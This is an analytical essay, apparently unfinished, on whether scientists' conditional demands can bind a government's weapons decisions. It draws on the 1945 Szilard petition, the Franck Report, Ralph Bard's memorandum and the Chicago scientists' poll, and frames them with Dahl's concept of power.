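# Can scientists' conditions bind a government's decisions on new weapons?

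## What a conditional demand is and what would count as binding a state

A conditional demand is a demand that someone not take a decision unless, or until, a stated condition holds. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago asked Harry Truman to rule that the country "shall not resort to the use of atomic bombs in this war unless" the government had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. The signers worked for the project that built the weapon, but they did not control it, and nothing obliged Truman to answer them.

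Scientists and engineers have since made similar demands about the hydrogen bomb, missile defence and nuclear testing. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic got into a dispute over the limits it set on military use of its systems. Some AI researchers now propose "if-then commitments", which are promises to adopt named safeguards or halt if a system shows a named capability. Whether conditions like these can bind a government depends partly on what "bind" means, because a state that does what its scientists asked might have done it anyway.

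The 1945 demands came from a small group of institutions. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. At its Chicago site, the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, scientists designed reactors for making plutonium. The lab's director, Arthur Compton, allowed the physicist James Franck to organise a study of the bomb's social and political implications (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). In May 1945, with Truman's approval, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee in Washington and chaired it. Its members included the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, as well as James Byrnes, who represented the President. The official charge quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) covers wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation.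 The committee also advised on how to use the bomb, which Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report* counts as part of its charge. Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Groves later wrote that the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone.

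### The five parts of a demand

A complete conditional demand has five parts: an addressee, a decision it forbids, a condition, a judge who decides whether the condition has been met, and backing. Backing is whatever the state loses or must answer for if it ignores the demand. The July petition has only the first three parts.

The petition's signers asked Truman to use his power as Commander-in-Chief, which made him the one official who could overrule the Army. They wanted him to forbid only the use of bombs "in this war". Their request did not cover building, testing or stockpiling bombs, or using them in any later war.

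Read strictly, the condition has four elements: the terms are public, they are detailed, Japan knows them, and Japan has refused. Earlier in the text, the signers also wrote of an announcement that would assure the Japanese of "a life devoted to peaceful pursuits in their homeland". That assurance is part of their reasoning, but the sentence that states the condition doesn't include it. An official could therefore publish harsh terms in full, wait for the refusal, and meet the condition as worded without doing much of what the signers intended.

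The petition names no one to judge whether its conditions have been met. Someone would have to decide how much detail counts as "in detail", and whether silence or a counter-offer counts as a refusal. By default these decisions fell to Truman, the person the condition would restrain. The economist Roger Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the best public judges of whether a state has kept to its stated conditions are independent observers, whom the state does not control and who are not hostile to it. He is writing about threats and promises between states, so his argument fits the petition only loosely, but the problem is the same. The Chicago scientists could not have found such observers because the weapon was secret. The petition's first sentence refers to discoveries "of which the people of the United States are not aware".

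As backing for its demand, the petition warned that use without restraint would weaken the country's moral position and make it harder to bring the new forces under control, but its signers had no means of imposing these consequences. Szilard seems to have understood this. In a covering letter for an earlier version, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) described the petition as resting on "purely moral considerations" and allowed that the President might well decide largely on grounds of expediency. The signers did not threaten to stop work, and if anything the government had leverage over them. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of Szilard's petition from the National Archives, found in the same file two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when their employment on the project ended. He infers that someone drew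 them up for use in retaliation.

### What "not unless" means

Let U stand for American use of the bomb and C for the condition. "Not U unless C" means that if C does not hold, then neither does U, which is equivalent by contraposition to "if U, then C." In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, C is a necessary condition of U. In the encyclopedia's example, using the key is necessary for opening a locked front door without violence, but one can turn the key and then decide to stay outside.

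So a Japanese refusal of properly published terms would have removed one bar to using the bomb without licensing its use. In their second request, the signers asked that, if Japan did refuse, Truman himself decide whether to use the bombs, weighing their arguments and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". In the body of the text they granted only that the nation "might then, in certain circumstances, find itself forced" to use them.

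Readers tend to take "unless" to mean more than "if not". In *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter compare two sentences. "No student will succeed unless he works hard" allows that a student who works hard may still fail. "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off" also suggests that students who goof off are sure to fail. From two experiments with different quantifiers, they conclude that "unless" asserts only what "if not" asserts, and that listeners infer the rest. A speaker can cancel this inference without contradiction, for example by saying that the answer is no unless you ask, and that it may be no even if you do.

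Listeners sometimes take "if" to mean "if and only if." *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel 2001) discusses a stock example, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Earlier linguists held that the hearer concludes there will be no money without mowing. Von Fintel thinks the hearer can safely conclude only that the money has some condition attached, since cleaning the garage might earn it too. The full two-way reading appears where the speaker could be expected to give a complete list, as on a notice that reserves a bus seat for disabled passengers and those over seventy.

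A petition to a President is probably more like the notice than the lawn. Its signers get one short text and no chance to add to it, and a hurried official could easily assume that the condition covers all their objections. He would then take Japan's refusal as permission to go ahead. The second request is meant to prevent that reading, but it works only if he reads that far.

Events can also satisfy a conditional demand without anyone having paid attention to it. On the textbook account, "if U, then C" is false only when the United States uses the bomb and the condition does not hold. It is therefore true if a faulty fuse keeps the bomb from being used, or if the government publishes its terms for reasons unrelated to the Chicago scientists.

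### Advice, forecasts and threats

Of the many things scientists tell governments that resemble conditional demands, advice is the closest. Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, classifies experts by how they affect the decision-maker's options. An "honest broker" clarifies the options or adds to them, while an "issue advocate" tries to reduce them, often to one. By that standard, a conditional demand is a limited form of advocacy, because it removes one option from consideration until stated conditions are met.

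In practice, advice is hard to separate from advocacy. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, argues that governments mostly want experts' judgment on matters where knowledge is incomplete and no single discipline has the answer, and that such judgment mixes technical and normative considerations. For example, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the four physicists on the Scientific Panel reported that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The first conclusion relied on a guess about Japanese politics and the second on a value judgment, but the panel presented both as scientific advice, whereas the July petition was openly advocacy. Robert Gilpin (1962), in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, wanted better ways to fit such advisers into government.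 Levine's review of that book, *Mixing Science with Politics*, notes that technical advice cannot be separated from political choice, yet in a democracy political choice is the job of elected officials.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which an official can believe or disbelieve but cannot comply with. The petition contains a forecast that the first nation to use the bomb may be "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". A forecast that states a necessary condition is still not a demand. The Federation of American Scientists' essay on Gilpin's book, *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, quotes the report of Franck's group that any international agreement to prevent nuclear armament "must be backed by actual and efficient controls". This is a claim about what an agreement would need in order to work, and it does not forbid anyone from doing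 anything.

Unlike an unconditional protest ("never use this"), which only requires the state to refrain, a conditional demand includes something the state can do before using the weapon. This is presumably why scientists who hope for a hearing prefer it. It also makes the demand easier to get around, because an official who approves the weapon's use can often claim that the condition was met.

An ultimatum adds a threat to the demand. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, classes threats and promises together as conditional strategic moves, and an ultimatum needs both. Suppose the Met Lab's scientists had said they would walk out unless Truman published the terms. Groves would have had to believe that they would leave if Truman did not publish them and stay if he did. Otherwise Groves would have had no reason to give way. Myerson makes the deterrent value of a threat proportional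 to the probability that the threatener carries it out after a provocation, minus the probability that he carries it out without one. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, traces the underlying idea to his time in graduate school, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An ultimatum from scientists therefore has no force if they cannot commit themselves to leaving.

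Contracts and statutes supply what the petition lacked. In a contract, the other side has agreed to the condition, and a court can decide whether it has been met. In a statute, the legislature sets the condition and can name an agency or court to judge it. *Back from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes health, safety and environmental laws that made costly information "a precondition for doing many kinds of business" and gave agencies the authority to interpret it. Those laws put the condition on companies and made the state the judge. A legal condition on a state's own weapons is harder to obtain because the state must first accept it by signing the contract or passing the law.

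### Four questions about binding

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl defines power this way: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he sends them left and they would otherwise have gone straight ahead. Dahl measures power as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher asks politely and the chance stays at 1 per cent, the teacher has no power over him by asking. If the teacher threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 per cent, the teacher's power over his holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

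For a conditional demand, the response to look for is that the state holds off while the condition is unmet. The demand's power is then

P(state holds off, given the demand) − P(state holds off, without the demand).

Dahl adds that the attempt to exert power must come before the response, and that the two parties must be connected in some way. A petition in a file that the President never opened does not meet the second condition, whatever the President then does.

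To bind a state, in the sense used from here on, is to change or stop a decision that it would otherwise have taken, because the condition is unmet. Four questions settle whether a demand has done so:

1. Did the demand reach the person who decided, in time to matter?
2. Did that person understand it as written?
3. Did the condition hold, on its own terms, when the state acted?
4. Would the state have acted differently without the demand?

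The second question matters because a petition could change a decision even if the condition in it played no part. For example, an official might mistake a petition for notice of a strike and postpone an attack to protect the production schedule.

On the third, a bound state cannot act while the condition is unmet. It can either give up the action or bring the condition about first.

The fourth question is the hardest. Dahl concedes that his formal definition presupposes observations that are often impossible to make, and nobody can compute the second probability for a single decision in a single war. Historians instead have evidence of what officials planned before the demand arrived, what reasons they gave one another in private, and whether anything changed afterwards. A settled plan that predates the demand and does not change is strong evidence that the demand did not bind. A change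 of plan just after the demand is weaker evidence that it did, because other events in the same weeks could have caused the change. The difference between the two probabilities can also be negative, meaning that the demand makes compliance less likely. Dahl mentions a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, and a minister who resents a petition might hurry for a similar reason.

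In a dispute among international lawyers, Goldsmith and Posner (2021), in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, defend a theory that states keep to treaties and customs when doing so serves their interests. They do not deny that leaders may wish to obey the law, but they leave that wish out of the theory because it explains nothing about when states comply. When a state has done what scientists asked, its ordinary interests are likewise the first place to look for the reason.

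### A minefield in a strait

Suppose a navy's engineers have designed a new sea mine. They write to the defence minister that the navy must not lay the mines in a certain strait unless every shipping line that uses the strait has had an accurate chart of the minefield for ten days.

In one version of the story, the minister reads the letter and understands it, but the navy has already planned to send out the charts two weeks before laying the mines, because it needs neutral freighters to keep coming. It follows that plan, so the condition is met, but the same would have happened without the letter. This is coincidence, in which the state acts as the demand asked but for reasons of its own. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2012) discusses a proposal to use the word "luck" for cases where people get what they want without trying. The word does not quite fit the engineers, because they did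 try. Their trying made no difference, though anyone outside the ministry would think they had influence.

Now suppose the minister has no such plan. The letter troubles him, and two days before the operation he has the radio announce that parts of the strait are dangerous, but he sends no charts. He tells his colleagues that he has dealt with the engineers' point, and the navy lays the mines on schedule. This is substituted compliance, in which the state does something weaker than the condition required and treats the condition as met. The letter led to the broadcast, which may have saved a ship or two. In Dahl's terms, the engineers had power over whether the navy gave a warning but not over whether it laid mines in uncharted water. That second decision was the one they had tried to forbid, so they influenced the state without binding it.

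A craftier minister might meet the condition as written by sending every line an accurate chart, ten days ahead, at a scale no captain can read. Myerson warns that no finite number of words can specify exactly what someone is asking for, and that a starkly worded condition encourages the other side to meet it in a way that defeats its purpose. He recommends stating general principles and relying on a sympathetic audience to interpret them. That would be risky for the engineers, who have no such audience. If they had asked for "adequate warning", the minister would have decided what was adequate.

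In the last version, the minister publicly promises to respect the condition, then lays the mines without charts or a broadcast. Half the engineers resign, two neutral ports close to the navy, and parliament cuts his budget. The demand had backing, and the state was penalised for the breach. The state was still not bound, because it took the decision the engineers had tried to forbid, and did so when it wanted to. But one breach does not show that the demand had no power. Dahl's teacher had real power over the threatened student, even though there was still a 1 per cent chance that the student would not read the book. Guzman, replying to Goldsmith and Posner in *The Promise of International Law*, argues that rational states have reason to value a reputation for keeping their obligations. A minister who remembers the closed ports may wait for the charts next time. If he does, and would not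 have done so otherwise, the engineers will have bound that later decision.

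## Whether the 1945 demands reached the people who decided

Whether a demand arrived in time depends on who decided to use the atomic bomb and when, and historians disagree about both. Groves told a television interviewer around 1963 that some writers imagined a formal paper in which the President named a place and a date, but "that is not the way it was done." Wellerstein, who presents the interview among the documents for *The Most Awful Responsibility*, warns that Groves's late recollections are self-justifying. Truman told journalists in a December 1945 speech that he had made the decision at Potsdam, the Allied conference in Germany in the second half of July. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005) reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice, while Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used.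 Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans".

The plans were old. In April 1945, Groves wrote in the paper he prepared for Truman's first full briefing that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

### The committee's vote and Szilard's visit to Byrnes

The Interim Committee met with its Scientific Panel on 31 May. Over lunch, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the group discussed Lawrence's suggestion that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. They rejected it because the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the weapon would lose its shock value. On 1 June the committee agreed to Byrnes's proposal to advise Stimson that the bomb "should be used against Japan as soon as possible". The members wanted to hit a war plant surrounded by workers'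 homes, without warning. Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June.

Even the committee only gave advice. Arneson (1990), who had been its secretary, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* that Stimson "did not ask their opinion about use". Stimson thought that question was for him and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, to take to the President. A demand from Chicago therefore had to reach Stimson, Marshall or Truman, and after 1 June it also had to overcome a contrary recommendation.

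Szilard had tried to reach the President before the vote. In March he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the years after the war, when an enemy might smuggle bombs in along the American coast and truck them into the cities. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*). Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, but got an appointment with Byrnes instead. He took with him the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director at the Met Lab.

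By Szilard's account, Byrnes worried about the Soviet hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Byrnes refused to show the memorandum to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In an earlier interview in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Arneson said that Byrnes had more weight on the committee than anyone else because he represented the President. So the man who went on to propose the recommendation of 1 June had heard the scientists' case in person and disagreed with it.

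### The Franck Report

Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff about the committee on 2 June, but it is unclear how much he told them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the committee's conclusions, while Byers thinks he left out the advice to use the bomb at once. The Franck Report itself, completed in Chicago nine days later, fits Byers's version better. The scientists wrote as if whether to use the bomb were still an open question, and they hoped the committee's creation meant the government had recognised the political implications of their work.

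James Franck chaired the group of seven, which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. Building more bombs than anyone else would not make the country safe either, because a surprise attack could destroy its crowded cities first. The remaining option was an international agreement, but other governments would be slow to trust one proposed by a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The military advantage and the American lives saved by a surprise attack on Japan might not outweigh that loss of trust.

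The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in the desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, which in June 1945 still meant the wartime allies. The United States could then use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and "the public opinion at home" both approved. The government might first send Japan an ultimatum to surrender or at least evacuate the target area.

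Unlike Szilard's later petition, this condition relied on judges outside the American government. Allied governments would have decided for themselves whether to consent, and the demonstration would have ended the secrecy that kept outsiders from judging. The requirement of public approval at home was vaguer, since the committee did not explain how anyone would establish what the public had sanctioned.

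Franck and his colleagues left most of this out of their summary, however, and wrote only that a demonstration would let the government "take into account the public opinion" of America and other nations before deciding about Japan. A government can take an opinion into account and still act against it. An official who read only the summary would have found advice against an unannounced attack, but no requirement that anyone consent to a later attack.

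The committee also thought that if international control was out of reach, the United States should put off even a demonstration, because the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" it. They estimated that the next stage of production would give the country a substantial stockpile in five or six years, and wanted the race to start after that. But they said postponement might be unwise if the public would not support further development without seeing the bomb work. An official who wanted a rule would have had to extract one from several conditional recommendations.

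Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him that Stimson was out of town, which the museum says was untrue. Arneson, who received the report, gave a more innocent explanation some forty years later. He recalled that Franck and Compton arrived on a Saturday, when neither Stimson nor his assistant George Harrison was at work. But 12 June 1945 was a Tuesday, so his explanation cannot be right as he gave it.

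Compton had attached a letter complaining that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb would probably save, or the danger that, if it were not used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Byers considers the complaint mistaken and thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's impact. She is clearly right about the lives, since Franck and colleagues weighed "the saving of American lives" and judged that other harms might outweigh it. Compton's motive is harder to judge, because Burr notes that he also urged Stimson to study the report.

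Harrison decided that the report was a matter for the Scientific Panel. Compton, who had carried the report to Washington with his objections attached, sat on the Panel and helped to answer it. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) favoured direct military use. Arneson conceded that the Panel never received a copy of the report, but said its members did not need one because they knew what their colleagues thought.

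The Interim Committee met again on 21 June and reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, on an urban-industrial target. This was the only meeting where the Franck Report might have changed the recommendation. Five days later Harrison sent Stimson a memorandum summarising the report's arguments. Stimson may never have seen the report itself, but its arguments probably reached him in Harrison's words, after the committee had twice advised against them. Rabinowitch later remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

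Military censors altered the surviving text in ink. They changed "million" to "thousand" in a description of the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb. They also blotted out a sentence that followed the explanation that fear of Germany had driven the work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed a censored version in May 1946.

### Two versions of a petition

By July Szilard had given up on persuading the government with policy arguments and turned to a petition on moral grounds. The first version to collect many signatures is dated 3 July. In it, Szilard (1945), *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to forbid any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and gave no condition under which their use would be acceptable. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this version, but Szilard never submitted it. Some colleagues objected to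 the wording, so he rewrote it to win broader support. The 17 July version, which included the condition about published terms, had 70 signatures, including his own.

In the reasoning of his 3 July text, Szilard had already written that the country ought not to use the bomb, "at least not unless" it publicly announced its terms and gave Japan an opportunity to surrender. The museum therefore overstates his original position when it describes it as a plea to avoid using the bomb "at all costs". The rewrite moved this condition from the argument into the request. An official who published the terms, got a refusal and then used the bomb would have breached the first request but met the condition in the second.

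Szilard also softened the passage on what would follow if Japan refused to surrender. On 3 July he wrote that the nation would face a situation that "might require a re-examination of her position". Two weeks later he wrote that it might "find itself forced" to use the bomb. He also dropped two paragraphs on the bombing of cities. One had called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities", and the other had compared the American air raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years before. In those paragraphs he objected to destroying cities at all, and announcing terms to Japan would not have met that objection.

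Szilard did gain something in return. The earlier phrase, "the present phase of the war", would have let Truman declare a new phase whenever he liked. Szilard replaced it with "in this war", and the new condition at least named things that Truman would have to do. He still seems to have given up a lot for a net gain of eleven signatures in Chicago, but he had modest hopes for any version. In his 4 July letter to colleagues at other sites, *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he wrote that "however small the chance" of influencing events, it mattered that many scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record". More signatures served that purpose, although the wording mattered more for binding Truman.

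Few people could have signed the petition. Groves's rule was that people should know only what their own jobs required, so many on the project did not know they were building a bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner took the petition to the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, where the military authorities stopped its circulation, saying it implied that there was a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

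Howard Gest, who signed a petition at Oak Ridge and later became a microbiologist, went through the government's file to find out what had happened to the petitions. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signers of three petitions. The one he signed set a different condition from Szilard's, so the official who opened the package would have found more than one demand in it. The Oak Ridge signers wanted the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction", and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of refusing to surrender. They did not mention published surrender terms.

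### From Chicago to a secret file

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. On 19 July he gave Compton the sheets and an envelope addressed by hand to the President, asking that only the person authorised to open Truman's mail open it. Truman was already in Potsdam. Compton gave the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols sent them to Groves on 25 July, and Groves's office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Harrison put them in the secret file. Gest found the envelope in the archives, roughly torn open, with no receipt markings and a single sheet inside, signed by twelve people.

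Gest thinks Groves devised this route to keep the petition from Truman. The route itself is weak evidence of that, because it follows the ordinary chain of command, but the timing is better evidence. Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to the President with comments, since this would help to confine the scientists to "proper channels". Groves then took a week to move them across Washington. By then the final strike order was complete. Wellerstein dates it to 25 July, the day Nichols wrote his letter.

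In a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, Arneson gave the official reasons for not sending the papers to the White House. He wrote that the "proper authorities" had already settled the question of use, that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that sending the papers would serve no useful purpose, particularly as the President was out of the country.

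Truman's absence is a poor excuse for not getting the petition to him. As the conference was ending, Arneson himself flew to Potsdam with a sealed package containing Truman's planned statement about the bomb, and arrived before the President's party left. Washington could therefore get a document to Truman quickly when it needed his approval. Stimson also seems to have been within reach. Gest and the museum both write that he was still in Europe when the petition came in, but Gest notes elsewhere in his essay that Stimson had returned on 30 July.

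Arneson's appeal to the Scientific Panel is no better. The petitioners had gone to the President because the Panel had already rejected the Chicago scientists' view, so Arneson was treating the advisers who had rejected the demand as the proper people to deliver it. His remaining reason, that the authorities had settled the matter, was true, but it would still have been true if Groves had sent the petition on the day he received it.

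Szilard came to see the petition's route as his own mistake. In "My Trial as a War Criminal", a satirical story he published in 1961, victorious Russians put him on trial and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard gave it to the head of the project instead of sending it to the President, and should have known better.

### Groves's file on Szilard

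While the petition was circulating, Groves was looking for evidence against its author, Szilard, whom he had long kept under surveillance. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard at Oxford. In their letters, which appear in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Groves and Lindemann 1945), the two men discussed a conversation Lindemann had had with Szilard in Washington in 1943. Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if he had given away secrets in that conversation. Groves's letter predates the bombings, although the museum places the inquiry after them.

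Cherwell's reply of 12 July was little help. He wrote that Szilard's "security was good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had refused to discuss a point arising from their Oxford work because he now worked for the American government. Otherwise, Szilard had kept returning to his anxiety about the future of the world.

The two lists of the petition's signers were made later, one in late 1945 and the other in late 1946, according to Dannen. Few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, but others stayed away because they objected to the work, so their later careers do not show how much anyone used the lists against them.

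Groves also kept the petition from the public. When Szilard tried to release it after Hiroshima, the Manhattan District told him that Groves wanted it reclassified as secret. Szilard asked for the reason in writing and received a three-page letter stamped "Secret". The officer who wrote it thought the petition might lead readers to infer dissension within the project that could have slowed the work. The government declassified the petition in 1958, and until then Truman's critics could not ask him in public why he had not answered it.

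### Ralph Bard's warning

The scientists may have failed only because their papers arrived late or not at all. Ralph Bard's case is a partial test of this explanation. As Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, Bard knew the plan, had taken part in the discussions, and did not depend on Groves to deliver his papers. He wrote a three-paragraph memorandum on 27 June, and Harrison sent it to Stimson the next day. Szilard's petition took thirteen days to get from Compton to Stimson's office.

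Bard (1945), in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, wanted Japan to have "some preliminary warning for say two or three days in advance of use", mainly because of America's position as "a great humanitarian nation". He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the coming conference to explain Russia's position, give some information about the bomb, and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to make about the Emperor. He thought no one could judge the chances of success without trying.

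Stimson knew that Bard dissented from the recommendation to give no warning, because he mentioned it in his 1947 article defending the bombings. He did not mention Szilard's petition. Bard seems not to have made his case to Truman in person. Gest cites an account in which Bard, after leaving his post on 1 July, got an interview with Truman and told him that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. But Burr reports that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

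The plan did not change. The Allies' ultimatum from Potsdam on 26 July did not mention the atomic bomb, and no emissaries went to the China coast. Bard's memorandum had reached Stimson nearly six weeks before Hiroshima, and Stimson had some sympathy with its concerns. He had told Truman on 6 June that he was uneasy about bombing cities because it hurt America's reputation.

The test is imperfect because Bard asked for so little. He described his view as a "feeling" and requested only that "very real consideration" be given to a plan of this kind. Stimson could have given it that consideration and still said no. Bard was also leaving the government, so ignoring him had no consequences. A firmer demand from someone the War Department needed might have fared better. Still, a demand had to be delivered to have any chance of changing the decision, and Bard's case is enough to show that delivery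 did not guarantee success. The scientists who signed the petition could not have counted on it working even if Harrison had handed it to Stimson.

Stimson, the Secretary of War, could still impose a limit of his own on the plan seven weeks after the committee's vote. Groves wanted Kyoto as a target, but Stimson, who knew the city, crossed it off the list and refused each time Groves asked for it back. Groves was still describing this as interference almost twenty years later. On 24 July, Stimson told Truman that destroying the old capital might embitter the Japanese for so long that they would side with the Russians, and Truman agreed emphatically.

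## Whether officials understood what the scientists wanted

Stimson could read Bard's argument in Bard's own words, but most of what Washington learned about opinion in Chicago came through other people's summaries, many by Arthur Compton. In July 1945 Compton obtained a count of votes, which looks harder to distort than a report or a petition. He asked the chemist Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to poll its scientists on how the country should use the bomb.

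### The July poll

Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, described how he went about it. He took excerpts of Compton's letter, marked "Secret", to eight section chiefs and asked each to show the questions to some members of his group, one at a time. The voters read five suggested procedures and put the number of the one closest to their own choice in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes:

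| Suggested procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
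| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration, but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and the section chiefs decided whom to ask, so the third who did not vote may have differed from those who did.

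Daniels dated the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The nearest Thursdays were the 12th and the 19th. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, places the poll before the Trinity test of 16 July, the first explosion of an atomic bomb. This suggests that the vote was on 12 July and that one digit of Daniels's date is wrong. If so, the voters did not yet know that the bomb worked, and Szilard had not yet finished the version of his petition that asked for published surrender terms. A study reprinted by the U.S. Army (1957) says Stimson referred the poll and the Franck Report to the Scientific Panel, but the panel answered on 16 June, weeks before the vote.

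Two people could summarise these ballots in opposite ways without misstating a number. An official who wanted to go ahead could have reported that 87 per cent of the scientists accepted military use, because procedures 1 to 3 all allow for it at some stage and drew 23 + 69 + 39 = 131 votes. Szilard could have reported that 83 per cent wanted a demonstration first, because procedures 2 to 4, which drew 69 + 39 + 16 = 124 votes, all begin with some kind of demonstration.

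The totals overlap because both include the 108 people, 72 per cent of the voters, who chose procedure 2 or 3. They opposed full use until Japan had been given a demonstration and another chance to surrender. Counting them as supporters to reach 87 per cent leaves out that condition and assumes that all of them would have approved of full use if Japan had refused. The wording suggests they would have, but nobody asked them. The 83 per cent figure combines them with 16 people who wanted no military use at all.

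The most popular choice on Daniels's ballot was also the vaguest, because the ballot did not define "military demonstration" or "full use". Kirstein's *False Dissenters* (2001) distinguishes several meanings that "demonstration" had at the time. It could mean an explosion over uninhabited land. A "military demonstration" could mean an attack on a military target with few civilian casualties, but officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing soldiers and civilians together. The official history *The Manhattan Project* uses it in roughly this last sense, for the direct military use that the Scientific Panel recommended.

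On the broad reading, Hiroshima was the military demonstration, and the three days before Nagasaki were the renewed opportunity to surrender. Procedures 1 and 2 then describe much the same first attack, and the 92 voters who chose one or the other, or 61 per cent, had endorsed it. On the narrow reading, an attack on the centre of a city was not a demonstration, and only the 23 who chose procedure 1 had endorsed such an attack. Support for the government's plan was therefore between 15 and 61 per cent, depending on how the 69 who chose procedure 2 understood "military demonstration". The narrow reading seems more natural, since a voter who was content to destroy a city at the outset could have chosen procedure 1. But procedure 2 included a pause after the first bomb, and some voters may have chosen it for that reason.

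Later writers chose one reading without mentioning that another was possible. The Army's study reports that "about two thirds" of the scientists wanted a preliminary demonstration on a military objective or in an uninhabited place. That figure understates the 72 per cent, and the description takes procedure 2 in its narrow sense. JF Ptak Science Books gives both the 87 and the 72 per cent, and says the results suited whoever was using them.

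Compton had to interpret the vote when Washington asked for his opinion on 23 July. According to JF Ptak Science Books, he replied, "My vote is with the majority", and said the bomb should be used "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". No procedure had won a majority, so Compton must have combined the votes for several procedures or treated 46 per cent as a majority. In the quoted reply, he also reduced the voters' sequence of demonstration, pause and full use to a general preference for restraint, which Stimson or Groves could have shared without changing anything.

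### How the conditions dropped out

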